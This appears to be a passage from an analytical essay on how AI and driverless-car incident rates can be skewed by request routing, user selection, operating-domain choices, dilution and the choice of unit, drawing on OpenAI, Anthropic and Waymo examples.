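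Moving queries between models can even lower both models' rates without preventing any incidents. Suppose the main model handles 10 million queries a month at 2.9 incidents per million, and the backup handles only very dangerous queries, 1 million a month at 100 per million. Then 1 million of the main model's queries, which cause 20 incidents per million on either model, are redirected to the backup. The main model's rate drops to 1.0 and the backup's to 60, but the total remains 129 incidents a month. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

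ChatGPT has had a router of this kind since September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system may switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. It makes this choice for each message, and the switch is temporary. OpenAI justified the plan with tests in which its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

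Good evidence suggests that people whom the router moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 were usually better off. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judged the updated GPT-5 to give 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test used hard cases, so the figure may not hold for ordinary traffic. GPT-4o's own record would have improved too, because it no longer handled the conversations that were moved.

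Rerouting very little traffic can have this effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. If a router sent nearly all of them to another model, the original model would lose almost all its exposure to suicide risk and still answer about 99.95% of its messages. High overall coverage is therefore weak evidence that a developer has not selected its cases, so readers need coverage figures for each stratum.

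TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who objected to being switched from their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotional or touched on legal matters.

Anthropic redirects some requests to a model that is safer because it is less capable, whereas OpenAI's backup is safer because it behaves better. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged the model capable enough at hacking and biology to give an attacker serious help. It therefore used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request, to send flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

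Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Fable 5.2 currently sends biology requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also send some flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8, the oldest of these models, therefore receives suspicious requests from all the newer ones. If somebody published a misuse rate for each model, Opus 4.8 could easily have the highest for that reason alone.

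Such a table would also depend on details few readers would think to ask about. After a switch, Claude's apps keep the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so an incident twenty messages later would count against Opus even if the subject had changed. ChatGPT's router can switch back at the next message. Under the same Anthropic policy, software companies that use Fable through the API get a refusal instead of a switch, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

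Testers have already run into this problem when measuring capability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable got 93% when Vals AI included Opus 4.8's answers to the flagged questions, and 56% when it counted those questions as failures. Anyone calculating an incident rate would similarly have to choose whether to count a redirected request toward the model the user picked, count it toward the model that answered, or leave it out. They would also need to know that a switch had happened. Willison reports that Anthropic at first planned to limit Fable's help with some kinds of AI research without telling the user, but reversed this after protests.

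Routers also change case mix when they are used only to save money. Many companies send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) tested two such routers on recorded user requests, with each set to send half of the non-sensitive requests to the stronger model. One of them, RouteLLM, sent self-harm requests to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. The estimate is based on 164 distinct prompts, and the second router showed no clear difference for self-harm. Still, a company using RouteLLM could unintentionally make its stronger model's record on self-harm look better, while people in distress would get the weaker model more often.

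This could be harmless if the stronger model were no better on those subjects. Chen tested that with exam questions whose correct answers were known. Both routers sent questions about medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weaker model 13 to 42 points more often than other questions. A router that knew in advance where the stronger model would help would have had gaps of only 1 to 11 points, so the stronger model's usefulness doesn't explain most of the difference.

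Referring a patient to another hospital has much the same effect on the figures. A small hospital that sends its sickest heart patients to a specialist centre lowers its own death rate and raises the centre's, and the patients may well live longer. OpenAI's router resembles a referral, and also the New York hospital's decision to move its difficult cases to its best surgeon. Anthropic's fallback is less like a referral and closer to a partial refusal for a legitimate biologist, who ends up with a model that Anthropic chose because it has less knowledge of biology.

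An AI company should be able to track the outcome more easily than a hospital can, because it holds the logs of both models and could publish a combined rate. It loses this advantage when a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, because it may never learn whether the person called.

### Choosing the users

A developer can also move some users to a separate product before they type a request. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system automatically moves users there if they give an age in that range or if it estimates that they are under 18. The stated purpose is stronger protection. If teenagers are more likely than adults to come to harm, the move will also lower the adult version's incident rate, even if the teen version protects nobody.

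That could plausibly happen. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent's account received an alert. Other protections worked, including a refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. If OpenAI agreed, it would also remove a high-risk group from its incident figures. Some of those teenagers would probably turn to another chatbot, perhaps one with fewer protections.

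Errors in estimating age also make incident rates harder to interpret. Adults mistaken for teenagers get a restricted product, while teenagers mistaken for adults remain in the adult figures without the extra protection.

For the most dangerous capabilities, developers check who the user is. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Suppose Anthropic published a rate of criminal misuse for each. Fable's rate would be low because classifiers keep most hacking requests from reaching it, and Mythos's would be low because the users making such requests are professionals whom Anthropic has vetted. Neither rate would show what the model would do if the public could ask it anything.

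The same caution applies to any staged release. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June. Starting with a small group is sensible because the developer can find problems while few people are exposed to them. But a low incident rate among these security professionals would have been poor evidence of the rate to expect among the general public.

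Vetting disadvantages harmless people who cannot prove they are harmless or have not yet done so. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that automatic monitors would reroute suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and acknowledged that this would sometimes affect legitimate work. Individuals could regain access by verifying their identity. Anthropic's programme for biologists is for organisations, so a researcher working alone may be unable to get access. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can answer one person's question and refuse the same question from another.

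Selling to businesses instead of the public would greatly change a developer's case mix. In the Claude conversations from December 2025, disempowerment potential was at least eight times as common in talk about relationships as in software work, so a developer whose customers were all software firms would have a large advantage on per-use incident rates. There can be good safety reasons for selling only to businesses, since an employer can train and supervise its staff, but people who wanted help with their own lives would lose access.

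Price can have a similar effect. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for each use, because it expected more demand than its computing capacity could serve. Such a charge probably discourages someone who wants to chat about a break-up more than a company with a software budget, though any effect on an incident rate would have been a side effect.

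Choosing countries or languages could work in the same way, though this is not a documented case. A developer might withhold a chatbot in a language in which it has done little safety testing. That would protect speakers of the language from a model that handles their crises badly, but it would also remove a high-risk group from the denominator. Many of those speakers would have to use a chatbot in a second language or a local product that nobody has tested either. Driverless-car companies make a comparable choice when they decide which streets to serve.

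### Evidence that would separate prudence from selection

A prudent developer restricts a use when the alternative is likely to be better for the people involved or when answering would endanger somebody else, whereas a developer managing its incident rate restricts any use that raises the average, even where its model is the best help available. The most useful evidence for telling them apart is a comparison, made before the restriction, between the developer's model and whatever the affected people would get instead. OpenAI's clinical comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o is this kind of evidence. It is harder to obtain for refusals, because the alternative may be a search engine, a rival chatbot or nothing.

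A biological attack would be catastrophic, but attacks are so rare that a monthly incident rate would almost certainly include none, with or without a filter. A developer trying to improve its rate would do better to block subjects that produce frequent, countable incidents, such as relationships or self-harm. Anthropic's biology restrictions, though very broad, therefore look like an attempt to prevent a disaster, as the company says they are.

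Whether a company later loosens a restriction can also indicate why it imposed it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) admits that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to let through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A company that wanted only a low incident rate would have had little reason to start allowing those questions. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may relax a filter just to avoid losing customers. The change also means that Fable incident rates from July and September would cover different sets of questions.

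An outside reviewer could go further by comparing a dated log of every change to the filters, routing rules and eligibility rules with the dates on which the developer measured its incident rate. If the developer tightened the filters just before each measurement and loosened them afterwards, it would be hard to explain the changes as caution. The reviewer would also need to know how many requests were refused or redirected in each stratum, and to read a random sample of them to estimate how many were harmless. The developers' announcements give some totals, such as the share of sessions with a fallback, but totals cannot show whether the refused or redirected requests were the ones the model handled worst.

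## What driverless-car crash rates show about choosing where to operate

A driverless-car company decides in advance where, when and in what weather its cars may drive, and on which roads. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides which queries and users to accept, but the effect is easier to measure for cars because police have long recorded where human drivers crash. Researchers can use those records to estimate how much switching roads would change a company's crash rate if its cars drove no better or worse than before.

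### How much the risk of a mile varies

In the 50 most populous urban areas of the US, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets (ordinary roads) as on freeways. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports this figure from a study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The difference between cities can be even larger, as the rate on surface streets alone is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston.

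Injury crash rates also vary widely between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. These estimates give most weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's own cars drive most. A company whose cars had injury crashes as often as local drivers did could therefore cut its rate by 71% just by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix.

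The time of day greatly affects the risk of a single mile but has a smaller effect on the overall rate. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates in Waymo's main cities are two to five times the average on weekdays, and up to six times at weekends. But people drive only about 1.5% of their miles in those hours. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 6% of its miles then, about four times the human share. If a mile at night is four times as risky as any other mile, that schedule alone would raise a fleet's crash rate by about 13%.

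The effect of weather is harder to measure because official estimates of how far people drive are usually annual averages, which don't show how many of the miles were in rain or snow. Waymo's main cities get very little snow, so its record is not evidence of how safely its cars drive in snow.

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a study of how one driverless service grew in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they went where passengers wanted to go, and the human crash rate on those roads was more than 30% above the county average. The company's unadjusted crash rate could have risen by over 30% with no change in the cars. Starting on quieter streets was sensible for the same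 reason that releasing an AI model in stages is, and nobody has shown that the company did it to improve a published figure.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, some of the most visible public statistics on driverless cars came from California's disengagement reports. Companies testing on the state's public roads had to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles how many miles they drove and how often the car or its safety driver ended self-driving mode. Anyone could divide one number by the other and rank the companies.

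The ranking would have been misleading even if every company had tested on similar routes. Lin and colleagues note that the reports left out simulation and driving in other states or on private roads. A company could have done its hardest testing there and brought the software to California's public roads once it worked. The state also had different reporting requirements for testing and for commercial service. A company's most reliable cars might therefore have dropped out of its testing record when they began to carry paying passengers, which would have made the remaining record look worse.

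A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will also report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. This encourages a dangerous practice, because the easiest way to improve the score would be to leave the car in control for longer in situations it might not handle.

The department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. California has since adopted regulations that require broader safety reporting, so comparing figures from before and after the change would mix two different measures.

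### Driver assistance and the choice of easy miles

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate while a person supervises. Tesla, for example, has published crash figures for miles driven with its system switched on. People tend to use these systems on freeways, so comparing such figures with those for all human driving partly compares freeways with other roads.

The ratio for fatal crashes shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose a system is exactly as safe as a human driver on every type of road, and the risk is 1 for a freeway mile and 2.3 for a surface-street mile. If 90% of the system's miles are on freeways, its average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 1.13. If people drive a third of their miles on freeways, their average is about 1.87. The system's fatal crash rate would then be 39% lower than the human average, even though it is no safer than a human driver on either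 type of road.

An analyst can correct for this by comparing freeway miles only with freeway miles. The drivers may still differ, since people who own new cars with these features may not be typical in age or in how carefully they drive. Even comparing the same people in the same cars on the same freeway would leave a problem, because the driver decides when to switch the system off. A driver who takes over when fog comes down moves a dangerous stretch from the system's record to the manual one, which lowers the system's crash rate and raises the rate for manual driving.

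US rules address only a small part of this problem. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so a driver can't keep a crash out of the data by taking the wheel at the last moment. But if the driver switched the system off ten minutes earlier because of fog, the crash is counted as a human driver's.

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of automated cars with a benchmark. The group included researchers from driverless-car companies, insurers and universities. They wrote the checklist for cars that need nobody behind the wheel, partly because a human driver makes the evidence harder to interpret. Companies may depend on customers to report crashes, the system is on for only part of a journey, and the driver may prevent a crash that the system would have caused.

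### How Waymo matches its benchmark to its roads

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to hand over to, so the company can count every mile of a journey. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers on the same streets. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Fatal crashes alone are still too rare for a useful comparison.

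Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because police record a two-car collision as one crash even though two drivers crashed, while a taxi company's figures count each of its own cars involved. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's figure with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

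Many people never report their crashes to the police, but driverless-car companies must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal government. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. On that estimate, there are about 1.47 injury crashes for every one reported (1 / 0.68).

The last step allows for where in each county the cars drive. Waymo divides the map into cells of about half a square mile, takes the human crash rate in each, and weights it by its own mileage there:

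expected crashes = Σ (Waymo's miles in a cell) × (human crash rate in that cell)

Hospital statisticians use a similar method to estimate how many of a surgeon's patients would have died with average care. For Waymo, it gives about 1,020 expected injury crashes, compared with about 180 actual ones. An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, made this kind of comparison over 56.7 million miles.

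The last two adjustments both favour Waymo. When the company introduced the weighting by cell in October 2024, the human benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to release notes from Waymo (2025). It rose because taxi passengers often want to go to dense parts of a city, where crashes are more common. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the latest reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Removing the weighting as well would lower it to about 66%, assuming the weighting still raises the benchmark by 29%. Most of the reduction therefore does not depend on these two adjustments.

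Other measures support this. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and it did not correct that comparison for unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

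Even with matching, the result depends on where the company operates. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco supplied 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected human crashes, so it strongly affects the overall reduction. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%. If Waymo had driven its Los Angeles miles in San Francisco instead, and both it and human drivers had crashed at their San Francisco rates, the overall reduction would have been 87%.

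A company can improve its crude crash rate by choosing easy roads, but choosing roads where people drive badly and its own cars cope well improves its matched rate. Using the matched rate creates a much better incentive, because putting safer cars on dangerous streets prevents more crashes. But the 82% reduction still depends partly on Waymo's mix of cities, so it would be a mistake to expect the same reduction in a new city.

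### Adding and removing freeway miles

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

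Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a crash rate would exclude them but include every freeway mile that the cars drove safely. If a car had later hit a road worker, the rate could have looked excellent until that day. California's regulators acted on these incidents as a warning sign, even though crash statistics do not include them.

An invented example shows how freeway miles alone can change the figures. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets and 2 on freeways, while a company's driverless cars have 0.8 and 0.6. The company has driven 100 million miles on surface streets and adds 50 million on freeways.

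| | Surface streets only | With freeway miles added |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 80 | 110 |
| Crude rate per million miles | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Crashes expected from human drivers on the same roads | 400 | 500 |
| Reduction against a matched benchmark | 80% | 78% |
| Reduction against a surface-street benchmark | 80% | 82% |

The crude rate improves because freeways are safer for everyone. The matched result gets slightly worse because in this example the cars' advantage over people is smaller on freeways. If the company forgets to add freeways to the human benchmark, its result appears to improve.

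It is reasonable to assume that Waymo's advantage is smaller on freeways, which have no ordinary intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions.

Removing the freeway miles raises the crude rate from 0.73 to 0.80, although the company has stopped doing something dangerous. If an insurer set premiums by the crude rate, a company whose cars kept driving into construction zones would have a financial reason to leave them on the freeway. With a matched benchmark, pausing freeway driving would slightly improve the company's result.

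Waymo's own benchmark leaves out freeways. The company says it focuses on surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles, but it does not make clear whether it subtracts those miles from the 271.3 million. If it doesn't, the error is probably small. If 10% of the miles were on freeways, and people have half as many injury crashes per mile there, the true reduction would be about 81% instead of 82%.

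### What matching cannot fix

Matching can correct only for differences recorded for both groups. The 82% figure accounts for place but not time of day. A separate Waymo study, which Awan also describes, matched both over 127 million miles and found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. More than half of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., so leaving out the time of day probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Weather could have the opposite effect. If a company takes its cars off the road during a storm, the human benchmark still includes the people who crashed in it.

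The results also depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is the right comparison for estimating how the cars change current traffic, but it does not show that they drive better than a careful person. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a narrower group, Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers did, but those of its then rival Cruise crashed considerably more often, so a comparison with local drivers does not automatically favor driverless cars.

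Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo answers this kind of criticism by saying that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes per version to analyse.

Federal crash reports alone are not enough to settle these questions. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under a standing general order, but not miles, hours or any other measure of exposure. Lin and colleagues add that a report may be incomplete or unverified, and that several reports can describe the same crash. The reports may also leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an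 ambulance.

The regulator has also changed which crashes companies must report. Since June 2025, they have generally had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage. This threshold doesn't apply if the crash involved only one vehicle or the automated car struck something. No human crash data follows the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its crashes that caused only property damage with those of human drivers. Anyone who compared the number of reports before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new threshold for an improvement in safety.

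Outsiders therefore depend on companies for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In their conference paper, Scanlon and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only Waymo had published mileage detailed enough for researchers to combine with the federal crash reports. A company with a poor record can avoid an unfavourable comparison by keeping its mileage private, although it may have ordinary commercial reasons for doing so.

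Researchers have tried to compare driverless cars with human drivers without using mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in the two groups. It also uses quasi-induced exposure, which uses one kind of crash as a proxy for the amount of driving. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such methods suit driverless cars, because the methods work only if the technology doesn't affect the chosen kind of crash, and a system that controls the whole journey could affect every kind. The objection is reasonable, but it comes from employees of the only company that publishes its mileage.

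Waymo's openness has already led to corrections. It credited comments from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes in its October 2024 release. One change in that release was to count crashes in which people reported injuries of unknown severity, which added a handful of cases. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash list against the federal reports and repeat its calculations, but they have to trust its count of miles. When researchers cannot remove a possible bias, the RAVE checklist recommends that they test how much it matters or make choices that underestimate the automated cars' safety, but neither precaution would reveal a wrong mileage figure.

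Even an accurate count of miles includes some that carry less risk of injury. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), while a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's advantage, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside and the reduction in crashes that inflate them is just as large. But the empty miles still count in the denominator, and Waymo decides how many its cars drive.

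## Lowering a rate by adding low-risk use or changing the unit

Empty miles are a mild form of dilution, which is lowering a rate by adding low-risk use to the denominator. An AI developer could dilute its rate much more. A taxi company has to drive a car to add miles, but a chatbot company can add millions of short, harmless queries by building its model into a search box.

### The arithmetic of dilution

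If a system causes H incidents in N uses, its rate is H/N. Adding M harmless uses changes the rate to

H / (N + M)

while H, the number of incidents, stays the same. Doubling the use halves the rate. The added use doesn't even have to be harmless. If it causes incidents at a rate of r, the new rate is (H + rM) / (N + M), which is lower than before whenever r is below H/N. Total harm then grows while the rate falls.

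Suppose Developer A, from the earlier examples, handles 10 million queries a month, a tenth of them high-risk. The table shows three ways it could lower its rate from 10.9 incidents per million queries to 1.99.

| | Queries (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million queries | Incidents per million high-risk queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 109 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Makes the model safer on high-risk queries | 10 | 20 | 1.99 | 11 |
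| Turns away 91% of high-risk queries | 9.1 | 18 | 1.99 | 100 |
| Adds 90 million ordinary queries | 100 | 199 | 1.99 | 100 |

In the last row the rate has fallen by 82% and there are 90 more incidents a month.

Ordinary product launches can dilute an incident rate without anyone intending it. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT's total, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report. If all these messages were additional and harmless, they would lower ChatGPT's incident rate per message by 7.8%. The real effect must be smaller, because people were already making images and some images do harm.

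ChatGPT has also lost some use that was probably low-risk, which raises the rate. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that coding help has fallen to 4.6% of requests and that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%.

### One set of events, several rates

A developer can also lower a rate by choosing a different denominator for the same events. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users, and how many messages, showed signs of three kinds of distress. These figures measure exposure rather than incidents, because they describe what users wrote, not whether ChatGPT answered badly.

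| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Signs of psychosis or mania were about half as common as signs of suicidal planning per user, but a fifth as common per message. The comparison is rough, partly because the two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If both used the broader definition, the gap between the two suicide figures would be wider.

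*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI figures of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At that size, 0.15% of users is about a million people, and 0.05% of messages is about 9 million. A company that wanted to reassure people could truthfully say that 99.95% of its messages showed no sign of suicidal thinking.

The rate also depends on the length of the period. Among people who use ChatGPT every week of the year, a weekly rate of 0.15% showing signs of suicidal planning could correspond to very different yearly rates. The yearly rate would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs each week, but about 7.5% if each week's group were a fresh random draw.

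Figures this low can also be mostly measurement error. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05% even if nobody had written about suicide. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

Changes in how people use a system can make incident rates measured in different units move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, a service's incidents double from 100 to 200 over a year. Tokens are the fragments of words a language model reads and writes, and an agent step is one action a model takes during a task, such as opening a file.

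| Unit | Amount, first year | Amount, second year | Change in incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.25 million | +60% |
| Dollars spent by customers | 10 million | 16 million | +25% |
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | none |
| Messages | 100 million | 250 million | −20% |
| Agent steps | 50 million | 500 million | −80% |
| Tokens | 50 billion | 1,000 billion | −90% |

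The company could announce a 90% improvement and a critic could announce a 60% increase in danger to users, both using correct figures. Part of this pattern is already visible in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A rate per message will therefore tend to look better than a rate per user.

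The best unit depends on how the harm happens. Mengesha and colleagues note that many of the people whose suicides made the news had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A rate per message would count such a case as one or a few bad replies among thousands of apparently safe ones, so a rate per user suits it better. For an agent, the whole task is usually a better unit than the step, because the developer decides how many steps to divide the work into. An agent that checks ten times before deleting the wrong file has a lower incident rate per step than one that checks once, but it does the same damage.

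Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to make afterwards. A developer should therefore choose its unit before seeing the results, and keep it.

Developers can also choose the unit for counting harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures and attacks involving AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. It states that its counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it has no figure for the number of agent runs. If a developer used the same counting rule for its own rate, an attack that reached 10,000 customers would add one incident to the numerator, the same as an attack that reached one customer.

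### A rate that fell while harm grew

Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent some of these problems by making analysts define the exposure first. Analysts start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate how harm and exposure changed between two periods and put the result in one of four categories.

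| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data are too poor to show a direction, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Their self-harm estimate falls under "mitigating". Between 2024 and 2025, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.67, while all conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell by 44% (1.67 / 3 = 0.56), while total harm grew by 67%. The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but its answer is about right.

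This choice of exposure protects the estimate against the simplest kind of dilution. If millions of people started using chatbots to plan holidays, the true number of conversations about self-harm would not change, and neither would the rate. In practice the researchers had no direct count of those conversations, so they had to build one from several assumptions:

- ChatGPT's weekly users grew steadily between published figures of 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were in the US.
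- OpenAI's share of web traffic to AI services can be used to scale ChatGPT's user numbers up to all chatbots.
- In every week of both years, 0.15% of each chatbot's users had a relevant conversation. OpenAI published that figure only once, in October 2025.
- Each of those users had one such conversation a week.
- Every chatbot answered as badly as ChatGPT's default model, which the researchers put at 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

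Because the third assumption fixes the share at 0.15%, the estimated exposure rises in proportion to the number of users. An influx of holiday planners would therefore raise the estimate and make the harm per conversation look lower than it was.

The entire improvement comes from the last assumption, which is based on OpenAI's deliberately hard test cases rather than ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this kind of bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods if it is stable. That is correct if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same proportion, but nobody has shown that they did.

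On the paper's own inputs, monthly harm rose steeply and then fell back to about its January 2024 level by December 2025, but the yearly totals show only an increase. The researchers estimate that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the US in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% share and the failure rates for those months gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in each. The same calculation gives more than half a million for July 2025, just before the assumed improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

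Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty model gives a 32% probability to "unclassifiable", 10% to "escalating" and the rest to "mitigating". The "mitigating" label may also be too strong even when the numbers are right. They interpret it as a sign that safeguards are working, but harm per conversation would also fall if the people seeking support in 2025 were, on average, in less danger than those in 2024. They do warn that total harm can be large and growing in a case they call "mitigating".

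### Proxies for exposure

When nobody publishes the amount of use, researchers have to rely on a proxy, a quantity they hope rises and falls with it. This is sometimes true even for driverless cars. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported US crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving only property damage, but estimated that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

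No source gave the industry's total mileage for 2025, so the estimate divides Waymo's mileage by Waymo's share of the industry. That share is the average of two figures, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage, because the two shares match only if every company crashes equally often per mile, and crash rates are meant to test whether they do. Using only the share of miles, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4, and using only the share of crash reports, about 7.5. The rate falls either way, but some of the fall may be because the regulator raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025.

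*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used official mileage for driverless testing in California. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the news was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so chance could easily explain it. Accurate mileage also cannot correct for a poor count of incidents. Over a longer period, monthly incidents in the news had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions that companies had to report to the state.

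Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, have no measure of use comparable to mileage. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved each star's weight every two years. A star is a kind of bookmark that shows a programmer was interested in a tool, but not how many fakes anyone made with it.

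### An index of incidents per use

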